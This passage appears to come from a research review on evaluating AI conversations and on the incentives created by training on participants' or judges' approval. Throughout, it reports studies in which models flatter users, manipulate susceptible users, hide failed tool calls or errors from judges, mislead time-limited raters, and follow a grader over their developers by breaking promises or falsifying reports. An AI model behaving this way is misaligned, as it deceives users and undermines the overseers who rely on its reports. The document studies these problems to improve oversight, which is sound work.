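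Outside ratings may also match participants' own less closely as a conversation goes on. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 conversations about topics such as friends, money and politics. After each conversation, the participants answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done in each reply. Eleven models then predicted those answers, and their accuracy fell from 87% in the first third of a conversation to 83% in the last third. But conversations with more than six exchanges were not significantly harder overall than shorter ones, so the effect is modest at the lengths tested so far.

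*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) has the longest conversations with participants' own ratings. It used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, each person reported how enjoyable and successful the conversation was, among other things, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. Four fairly small open models then judged the conversations. The best correlation with the participants' score was 0.32 for a model given the audio and 0.28 for one given only the transcript.

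Given one of the 91 most successful conversations and one of the 35 least successful, the best model judge picked the more successful one 94% of the time. But always picking the longer transcript was right 83% of the time, so the judge needed little insight to do well. For ordinary pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, against 61% for the length rule. These conversations were between humans, and larger models might do better, but there is no sign that the participants' experience is easy to judge from a half-hour transcript.

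Züfle and colleagues also put different judges' scores on a common scale. They run each new judge on 32 conversations with known participant scores, then multiply its scores by one number and add another so that their average and spread match the participants'. This makes the scores comparable but leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't correct a judge that ranks conversations wrongly.

The same group released 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI or a human agent. When outside raters compared calls and chose the more capable agent, a rater's choice matched the other raters' 84% of the time. The best model's choice matched theirs 65% of the time, no better than always picking the shorter call. This comparison doesn't include the callers' own opinions, so the 84% measures how reliably outside raters agree with each other, not how well they would have matched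 the callers.

### What outsiders recover and what they miss

Outsiders report what happened in a conversation more accurately than what the participant wanted. Lubrano and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had done various things and, for each, whether they had wanted it to. Eleven models predicted the first answer correctly 83 to 86% of the time and the second 77 to 83%, and every model did better on the first. When asked which of two replies the participant preferred, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three people who tried the same task on seven of the conversations scored between 50 and 72%.

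Feelings were even harder for the models to match. When participants marked a change of mood and chose a word for it from a list of 20, the models rarely chose the same word. Some misses were close, such as "nervous" for "jittery", but scores stayed low even when Lubrano and colleagues gave partial credit for similar feelings. Most of the models did no better when given the participant's psychological profile and mood beforehand.

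The disagreements in the search study had more ordinary causes. When users gave a much lower grade than the outsiders, they most often complained that the replies were too short to be useful, though a few found them too long. Two said the assistant had been slow, and one disliked its tone. An outsider can see how long a reply is but not whether that length suited the user. Suh and colleagues found the same difficulty with ratings of empathy, which participants explained by expectations they had never mentioned in the conversation.

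Reading more carefully would not always help. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026) compares transcripts of medical appointments with questionnaires in which the patients rated their own voice, cough and swallowing problems. A model filled in the questionnaires from the transcripts, leaving a question blank if the conversation did not cover it. Reviewers checked 120 of its entries, about two thirds of them blank, and found that the transcript justified all of them. But where the model gave a score, its chance-corrected agreement with the patient's score was only 0.47. The sample covered just 12 appointments, but it suggests that an outsider can interpret everything in the transcript reasonably and still disagree with the patient.

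Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how generously people rate, which have little to do with the conversation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested this with 90 people who had planned trips, presents, meals or courses of study with an AI and had rated 6,474 of its replies. Scores from model judges given no information about the person correlated with those ratings at 0.13 to 0.21. A judge also given a summary of the person's earlier conversations and ratings reached 0.36. But a simple method that looked up the person's score in a similar earlier case reached 0.33 without judging the new reply. Most of the improvement seems to have come from information about how that person tends to rate, which the retailer could not get from one project with one shop owner.

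## When the participant and the outside judge disagree

Suppose the retired retailer gives the plan for the small unit two out of five, although the shop owner gave the agent top marks. He may have rated it low because he doesn't know about her daughter, or she may have rated it high because the agent persuaded her. They may also understand the plan equally well and want different things from a shop. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations, because each lowers agreement in the same way. But the explanation matters for training, because her rating is the better guide if he lacks context, while his probably is if the agent influenced her.

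### Signs that separate the explanations

One way to check why they disagree is to have her explain her reasons to the retailer. If he raises his grade from two to four after learning that her daughter may take over the business, he was missing context. If he believes her and still gives a two because he thinks a business ought to grow, they are applying different standards. His other grades can confirm this. If he also marks down small plans by people who never used an AI, his low grade is weak evidence about the agent.

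A person whom an agent has persuaded will also have reasons, so it matters where those reasons came from. The agent never knew about the daughter, so it can't have invented her importance. But if the shop owner says that shops in retail parks usually fail, and the only source for this is a message the agent sent in week three, the retailer can check whether it is true.

Another check is to show her what the agent did out of her sight, such as using a guess instead of the real rent in the forecast. If she then lowers her rating, the original rating rested on a false belief. But this check won't detect pressure. If the agent wore her down with talk about the charm of small shops, she could read the whole log and feel the same.

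An evaluator can check for pressure by running the agent again with simulated clients who have the same finances but different leanings. If the forecasts changed the shop owner's mind, the agent should give much the same warning to a client who loves the large unit as to one who already doubts it. If it presses only the doubtful client, or steers everyone towards whichever plan is easiest to finish, the agent's influence more likely changed her mind. These runs are evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but the shop owner may still have had her own reasons.

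### Training on the approval of simulated users

The 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues is still the best demonstration that participants' ratings can go badly wrong. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

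| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that the user longs to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
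| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. At first, every user gave ratings that the model could exploit, which is implausible for therapy-style talk because many people would thank a therapist for a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background notes hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved properly with everyone else. It still told the two groups apart when the notes did not describe those users as gullible.

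An evaluator who samples such a model's conversations at random will mostly see good behaviour. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. Reading a model's reasoning could even reassure an outsider. When the researchers had a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

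### Adding an outside judge to the training

Williams and colleagues then had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried training the model away from the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere.

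The filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch because a helpful assistant might ask the same question.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style talk, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

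Giving the judge only a veto was a weaker remedy than having an outsider do the rating. The simulated user still supplied the reward, so training favoured replies that pleased the user and got past the judge. If the judge had supplied the reward, the model could still have learned to exploit whatever the judge overlooked. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate it.

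They tested no real users, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their results show that training on approval can produce lies and targeted manipulation when some users reward that behavior, but don't measure how many real users would reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout. One change in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a statement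 in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

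This case is weaker evidence that outside judges do better than participants than it seems. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. They also weren't strictly outside judges, because they had formed their impressions by talking to the model. Their advantage was probably that they knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave and were looking for departures from it. Outside judges who aren't asked about flattery can miss it as easily as users can. The company's automated tests came closer to outside judging, and their results generally looked good because none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

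### Flattery that outsiders mark down

The final version of the study by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) includes cases that outsiders had already judged. The researchers took four quarrels from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. They asked 1,605 people to imagine being the poster and to read a reply that took either the poster's side or the forum's. People whose reply took the poster's side rated it higher, said they would be more likely to come back for similar advice, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Half of one group believed that a person had written the reply, and it swayed them about as much as it swayed those who knew it came from an AI.

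Participants often called the flattering AI "objective" or "honest". Stanford University's account of the research (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery because models rarely say outright that the user is right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

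However, the experiment compared two extremes. The researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unacceptable, so some of the gap in ratings may come from users' dislike of being told off. In the live chats, people discussed their own quarrels and no outsider judged who was at fault, so some people who felt vindicated may have been in the right. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' reply to a letter about the study, adds that the appropriate human comparison depends on whether people use the AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant. Any single comparison is therefore imperfect, and it remains possible that users and outsiders apply different standards.

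In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. They also tested an ordinary version with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version gave the right answer in the end 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. Their average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary one.

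Accuracy was tested separately from the discussions, so the large gap between the two accuracy figures doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to the way the objective version expressed it. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite flattering, so the incentive to flatter may level off.

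In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. A model graded the finished emails without knowing which version had given the feedback, and found no significant difference in quality. An outside judge who saw only the finished emails would therefore have had no reason to rate the flattering versions lower.

Flattery may do some of its harm outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms people's views with a neutral one, and in two of its studies also with one that challenges them. The harm named in its title affects how people interact with one another, so neither a user who rates a pleasant chat nor an outsider who reads it is well placed to notice it.

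A model judge doesn't automatically correct for users' tastes either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI to confirm a dubious belief or take over a personal decision, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose the best. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it chose replies that could undermine the user's own judgement about as often as chance would have. Unlike users, who appeared to like such replies, the model didn't favour them, but it did little to screen them out.

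### What the participant may know better

A change of mind is not always a sign of manipulation, though the evidence of flattery could lead an outsider to think so. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order her a burger. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have recovered from an illness or decided that she had been too strict. Her two requests look the same in each case, and Alice is much better placed than an outsider to know why she changed her mind.

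Changing people's minds is also the purpose of some systems, such as the teaching assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues mention. A student who finishes a statistics course with the same opinions about statistics as before has probably learned little. If an outside evaluator penalised every change, the system would learn to leave people unchanged.

Relying heavily on an AI is not proof of harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to relying on a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. Whether this is bad depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient would consider their interest. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person would want, the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They also looked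 for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of the latter had sent a message that the AI drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Those who seemed to have acted against their values gave one much less often, probably because many already regretted what they had done. Regret is one of the better signs of influence, because the participant has come to agree with the outside judge. But it can't reveal a false belief that the person still holds, and most of the users who had adopted such beliefs expressed no regret.

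Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that reading single conversations has limits and that the ratings are hard to interpret. A rating applies to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply prompted it, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The higher ratings might even reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The researchers recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations.

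### Which of her wants should count

Even if the retailer knew every fact, he would still have to decide which of the shop owner's preferences the plan should satisfy: what she wanted in week one, what she wanted in week six, or what she would have wanted by week six if she had never used the agent.

Carroll and colleagues define this last standard precisely. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, and θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … for its state at each step. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each sequence these states could follow if the AI did nothing, written P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop), where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Under this definition, an AI influences her if its behaviour changes any of those probabilities. An accurate forecast that changes her mind therefore counts as influence, just as nagging does.

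Suppose that without the agent, there is a 40% chance that she would still want what she wanted in week one, and a 60% chance that a talk with the bank would have made her cautious and she would rather wait a year. The table gives invented scores out of ten that each version of her would give to three outcomes.

| Whose wants | Large unit | Small unit | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers in week one | 10 | 4 | 2 |
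| Hers in week six, with the agent | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Hers in week six, without the agent, if the bank made her cautious | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Hers in week six, without the agent, on average | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The last row weights the week-one scores by 0.4 and the cautious scores by 0.6. For the large unit, this gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The large unit scores best on the retailer's earlier wants, the small unit on her later wants, and waiting on the wants she would have had without the agent. She could understand the finished plan fully and rate it either a four or a nine.

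Judging by the shop owner's later wants rewards successful persuasion, as with Bob and the conspiracy content. Judging by her earlier wants holds her to the retail park whatever she learns, and can also reward an agent for pushing her into something she will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, although he will dislike the life once he has it. The shop owner might likewise get her large unit and find that she can't stand running it.

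The standard without the agent depends on a guess about how likely she would have been to keep her week-one wants if she had not used the agent. If the chance is 50% instead of 40%, the large unit scores 6 and waiting scores 5, so the verdict changes from waiting to the large unit. The change happens at about 43%, and nobody could estimate the chance that precisely for one woman and one shop.

More data about her preferences would not settle which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story behind such an example, with all the scores kept the same, can make the influence look welcome instead of sinister. The scores above fit a story in which honest forecasts changed her mind as well as they fit one in which the agent wore her down. An evaluator who prefers the week-six scores in the first story and distrusts them in the second is relying on a judgement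 about how her preferences changed.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that avoids choosing between the versions. The AI may act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Suppose that without the agent she would have had no finished plan by week six, and so would have had to wait. The large unit then fails the rule because her week-six self with the agent rates it 3 and waiting 5. The small unit fails because her cautious self rates it 5 and waiting 8. Only waiting passes, so under this rule the agent could not have helped her open either shop.

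The different versions of her might agree more readily about the agent's conduct than about the plan. None of them would want it to present a guess about the rent as fact, so the retailer can penalize that without deciding which shop she should have opened. Steering is harder to judge this way, because a user whom an assistant talks out of a trip to New York may be glad afterwards, even though they would have objected when they asked for the ticket.

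## What training rewards when the judge sees only part

The retired retailer can penalise the agent for presenting a guess about the rent as fact only if he finds out it was a guess. Otherwise, the agent gets the same grade as one that looked the rent up. Such grades, repeated over thousands of training runs, give the agent no incentive to check.

### Knowing what the agent knows

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty as the informed oversight problem. The usual example is an agent that has to write an original essay and plagiarizes a passage from an obscure book. The agent knows where the passage came from, but an overseer who has never seen the book does not, even if he is cleverer and better read than the agent, because he could have to search a whole library to rule out copying from one book. If his verdict determines the reward, plagiarism is rewarded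 as much as original work, or more if the copied passage is better than anything the agent could have written.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* (2016), an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a condition for avoiding this. The overseer's score must be an efficient estimate of the true value from the agent's point of view. This means the agent must be unable to predict, from everything it knows, whether the score will be too high or too low, which the plagiarist can easily do.

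In one of the entry's examples, an agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but his solutions don't match the agent's part, so he can't tell whether that part belongs to a complete solution. In another, the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't detect such messages. A comment on the entry points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its work is good by showing the rest of the solution. With the cat pictures, a short proof exists only when there is a hidden message, and the agent that could supply the proof has no reason to reveal it.

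Both situations arise in the shop owner's project. The agent can show the retailer the email in which the landlord quoted the rent, but it can't prove to him that it never put undue pressure on her. Even giving him everything the agent read may not be enough if the agent understood something in it that he doesn't. He needs to know whatever the agent knew that affects the grade, but not how the agent works inside.

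### From what happened to what gets rewarded

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a five-step mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. A run is a sequence of states s, which covers everything relevant that happened. Its true value, called the return, is G(s).
2. The judge sees only a record of the run, O(s). Different runs can leave the same record.
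3. From a record o, the judge forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind it.
4. The judge scores the record by its expected return under that belief: G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′.
5. Training looks for the policy π (the agent's way of behaving) with the highest average score over the runs it produces, J_obs(π). The developers wanted the policy with the highest average true value, J(π).

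In this model, the judge compares two records at a time without stating his scores. He usually picks the one he scores higher, with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores. In one setting of the model, he picks the higher-scored record 88% of the time when the gap is two points. With enough comparisons, a learning system can infer the scores from these frequencies, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. A system that assumes the judge saw everything will then treat his scores as the true values.

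### A supplier who never confirmed

Suppose an agent prepares business plans for many clients, and for each plan it must check that a supplier will deliver at the price in the forecast. The check fails in 40% of projects, perhaps because the supplier never replies. A project with a successful check is worth 6. A failure the agent discloses is worth 0, since the client can call the supplier herself. A failure it conceals is worth −4, because she may sign a lease relying on a price nobody confirmed.

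The judge sees a failure only if the agent discloses it in the file. When the file mentions no failure, the judge assigns probability q to a hidden one and so scores the project at (1 − q) × 6 + q × (−4) = 6 − 10q. An agent that conceals every failure gets this score on every project. An honest agent gets it on the 60% of projects where the check succeeds and 0 on the rest.

| Judge's suspicion q | Average score for concealing | Average score for honesty |
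|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| True value | 2.0 | 3.6 |

A trusting judge, with q at 0.1, scores the worse agent much higher than the better one. Giving him a more accurate belief does not fix this. If the agent conceals every failure, 40% of silent files hide one, so the correct value of q is 0.4. With that value, the judge scores the concealing agent at its true value of 2.0. But he applies the same suspicion to the honest agent's successes and scores that agent at only 1.2, so the concealing agent still gets the higher score.

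Lang and colleagues prove in general that a judge who knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly will score that policy correctly on average, even if he sees nothing of the individual runs. They call this case unrealistic, and the supplier example shows why correct average scores would not be enough for training, which rewards one run at a time. An agent that begins to disclose its failures loses 2 points on each one until the judge notices the change. Once he notices, he takes silence as stronger evidence of success, so he scores a concealed failure even higher than before.

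Disclosing a failure scores better than staying silent only if silence scores below 0, which requires q, the judge's probability that a silent file hides a failure, to be above 0.6. An accurate judge's q never exceeds 0.4, because at most 40% of silent files hide a failure. Under this scoring, a judge will train the agent to be honest only if the judge is wrong about the agent or deliberately marks silence down.

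### Two kinds of error and a theorem

Lang and colleagues measure how far the judge's score of a run, G_obs(s), lies above or below the run's true value, G(s). The overestimation error is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the underestimation error is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). A policy's errors are the averages of these over the runs it produces. Lang and colleagues then define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one.

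A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average score than the best policy. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The concealing agent meets this definition when q is 0.1. The judge scores each hidden failure 9 points too high, so the average overestimation is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0 for the honest agent.

Overjustification means that a policy lowers the average underestimation error but is worth less than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly hour with an adviser proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In the supplier example, suppose the agent could prove each success with a dossier of correspondence, but the time and fees involved lower the value of that success to the client by 1 point, to 5. If q is 0.7, silence scores −1, so the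 agent will prove its successes and admit its failures. The judge now knows how each project turned out, but the average project is worth 3.0 instead of 3.6.

An agent can prove its successes and keep quiet about its failures. When q is 0.2, this earns the most, because a proven success scores 5 and silence scores 4. The agent's average score is 4.6, but its true value is 1.4, which is worse than concealment without the dossiers.

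The theorem covers cases in which the same run always leaves the same record. If the highest-scoring policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy scores lower, the highest-scoring policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that at least one of the two errors is zero in any single run, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals the score minus the true value. Averaged over a policy's runs, overestimation minus underestimation therefore equals J_obs − J. The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for it, which requires higher overestimation or lower underestimation. Higher overestimation combined with the higher score is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with the lower true value is overjustification. In the supplier example with q at 0.1, J_obs − J rises from 3.0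 − 3.6 = −0.6 for honesty to 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 for concealment, and all of the increase comes from overestimation.

The theorem classifies what can go wrong but doesn't predict how often it will happen or how serious it will be. A judge's errors also don't prove that training has failed. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the judge overrates the best policy and training still selects it, and others in which the judge underrates the policy that training selects, but a better policy was available.

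### Why a new judge does not remove the problem

This argument does not require the agent to influence anyone. Lang and colleagues assume a single judge with fixed values who carries nothing over from one run to the next. The retailer nearly fits that description, so if he judges instead of the shop owner, training still rewards the agent for looking good on the record.

Which runs look alike depends on who judges them. An agent rated by the shop owner may learn to hide failed tool calls, while one rated by the retailer may learn to be careful in the log and careless about anything the shop owner would have to tell him about.

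### Installing software with a simulated judge

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated tasks, with a simulated judge who read only a log file. In the first, the agent installed graphics drivers and could then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. It could also redirect error messages so that a failed installation left no trace in the log. Ordinary training produced an agent that hid its errors unless the judge was very suspicious of a silent log. To prevent this when hiding an error carried a 1-point penalty, the judge had to believe that the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

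Too much suspicion caused a different problem. In one setting, CUDA had only a 10% chance of installing correctly, so the best policy was to stop after installing the drivers, which was worth 1 point. But stopping left a log with no errors, and the judge was 90% sure that such a log meant a hidden failure, so he scored it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible was worth −2.5 on average, and he scored that correctly. Training therefore favored trying to install CUDA, which nearly always failed, because the judge scored it higher than stopping.

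In the second task, the agent installed the programming language Python and could add the NumPy package, whose installer left no message if it succeeded. A judge who assumed that no message meant success trained the agent to skip NumPy. A sceptical judge trained it to produce long logs that the judge didn't want to read.

In the first task, the agent switched between these behaviours exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so with four exceptions. Both tasks have only a handful of states and no language model, so the results confirm the calculations but are not evidence about how often real systems behave this way.

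### What the judge's choices leave open

A developer who knows that the judge saw only part of the interaction could try to correct for this. Lang and colleagues found that if the learning system knows the judge's beliefs exactly, the judge's choices sometimes reveal everything that matters about the true values, but in other cases no amount of data is enough.

In the supplier example with q at 0.4, the system can work out that silence scores 2, and that this score is an average in which a concealed failure has 40% of the weight. A success worth 6 and a concealed failure worth −4 would produce that score, but so would values of 2 and 2, or 0 and 5. The judge would make the same choices in all three cases, but an agent trained on either of the last two would conceal its failures.

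The general result uses two matrices. B turns the true values of runs into the judge's scores, and Γ turns the rewards of individual states into the values of whole runs. The judge's choices determine the values up to a constant, plus anything in ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that different state rewards could produce (im Γ) and that leave the judge's scores unchanged (ker B). If it contains only zero, the choices determine the values up to a constant, and small mistakes about the judge's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the values.

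Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that knew the judge's beliefs in four settings of the installation tasks. Ordinary training missed the best policy every time. The informed version found it in three settings, but in one of those the theory left some ambiguity, and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth setting, the ambiguity led it to hide errors, as before. Modelling the judge's beliefs is therefore only a partial remedy, and a developer would also need to find out what a real judge believes.

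### Where real judges differ from the model

The judge in the model averages over every run that could explain the record. People don't do this, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic because they expect real judgements to be at least as bad. If the retailer doesn't know that a supplier check was part of the job, he can't notice that the file never mentions its result. He will then score silence as though q were 0, which gives concealment the full 6 points.

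Real evaluations often use several judges. In the supplier example, a panel's average score depends only on the judges' average suspicion. If nine judges put q at 0.1 and a tenth, who has seen this trick before, puts it at 0.9, the average is 0.18 and silence still scores 4.2. A panel can easily make the mistake of outvoting the one judge who understands the problem, because he looks like an outlier.

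A judge might also deliberately mark down silence, whatever he believes about the file. That would work for the supplier check. But Lang and colleagues give an example in which the judge cannot distinguish the best action from an inferior one, so no pattern of choices between records leads training to the best policy.

Remembering past explanations could help the judge more. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders starts from Christiano's idea of rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as good actions. But when a full explanation would lower the grade, the agent does better to withhold it. Saunders therefore suggests a judge who remembers every explanation and rewards only new information. An agent that hides a failed check and then explains how it did so would get both the good grade and the reward for explaining, but only once, because the judge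 would look for that trick from then on. Since each run counts separately, the agent gains nothing by saving the trick for later. The scheme works only if the judge can use an explanation of one trick to detect similar ones, and Saunders accepts that an agent might learn to carry out a deception long before it learns to explain it.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty for concealment inversely proportional to the chance of being caught. With q at 0.1, silence scores 5, so if an audit catches one concealed failure in 20, the penalty must exceed 95 points for concealment to score lower than disclosure. But a penalty that large could also hurt honest agents. An agent wrongly accused over just 1% of its successes would lose about a fifth of the points it earned from all its successes.

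The model also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training process that finds the highest-scoring policy. Real training falls well short of that, and an agent may never try the concealment that would have raised its score. In the model, the record depends only on what happened, but real agents write much of the record themselves, which gives them a more direct way to raise their scores.

### Raters with three minutes

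*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out whether real training produces such behaviour when the judges are human. Its raters had access to everything they needed but not enough time to use it, so in effect they too saw only part.

The researchers trained small language models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write programs for difficult coding problems. For the questions, the reward came from a model of human preferences, based in one version on judgements of this same task and in another on general chatbot comparisons. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs tended to write only two or three simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to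 judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% and 47.9% |

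Training hardly made the models more accurate, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

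*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the earlier paper's code. In the question task, the model that supplied the reward never saw the passage, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training saw too short an extract to work out the answer to about 87% of questions. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study.

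One of the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often lack the full text too, though the paper doesn't mention this. A reward model that has never seen the passage is an extreme case of partial observation, and the original result looks much like what the theory predicts for such a case. But Chandna and colleagues also ran the newer model with the text removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, the decline they had treated as a sign of trouble in the original. So missing information seems to have stopped the model from learning to be right, but the evidence that it teaches a model to mislead is weaker than the table suggests. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on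 users' ratings. How strong the effect is with outside raters remains uncertain.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the theory, training produces whatever behaviour one particular judge scores highly. A capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its judge rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used versions saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training.

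A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the automatic grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

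In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but later needed it to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred, so the late version mostly followed the grader over its own developers. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, but their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. This makes it less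 likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

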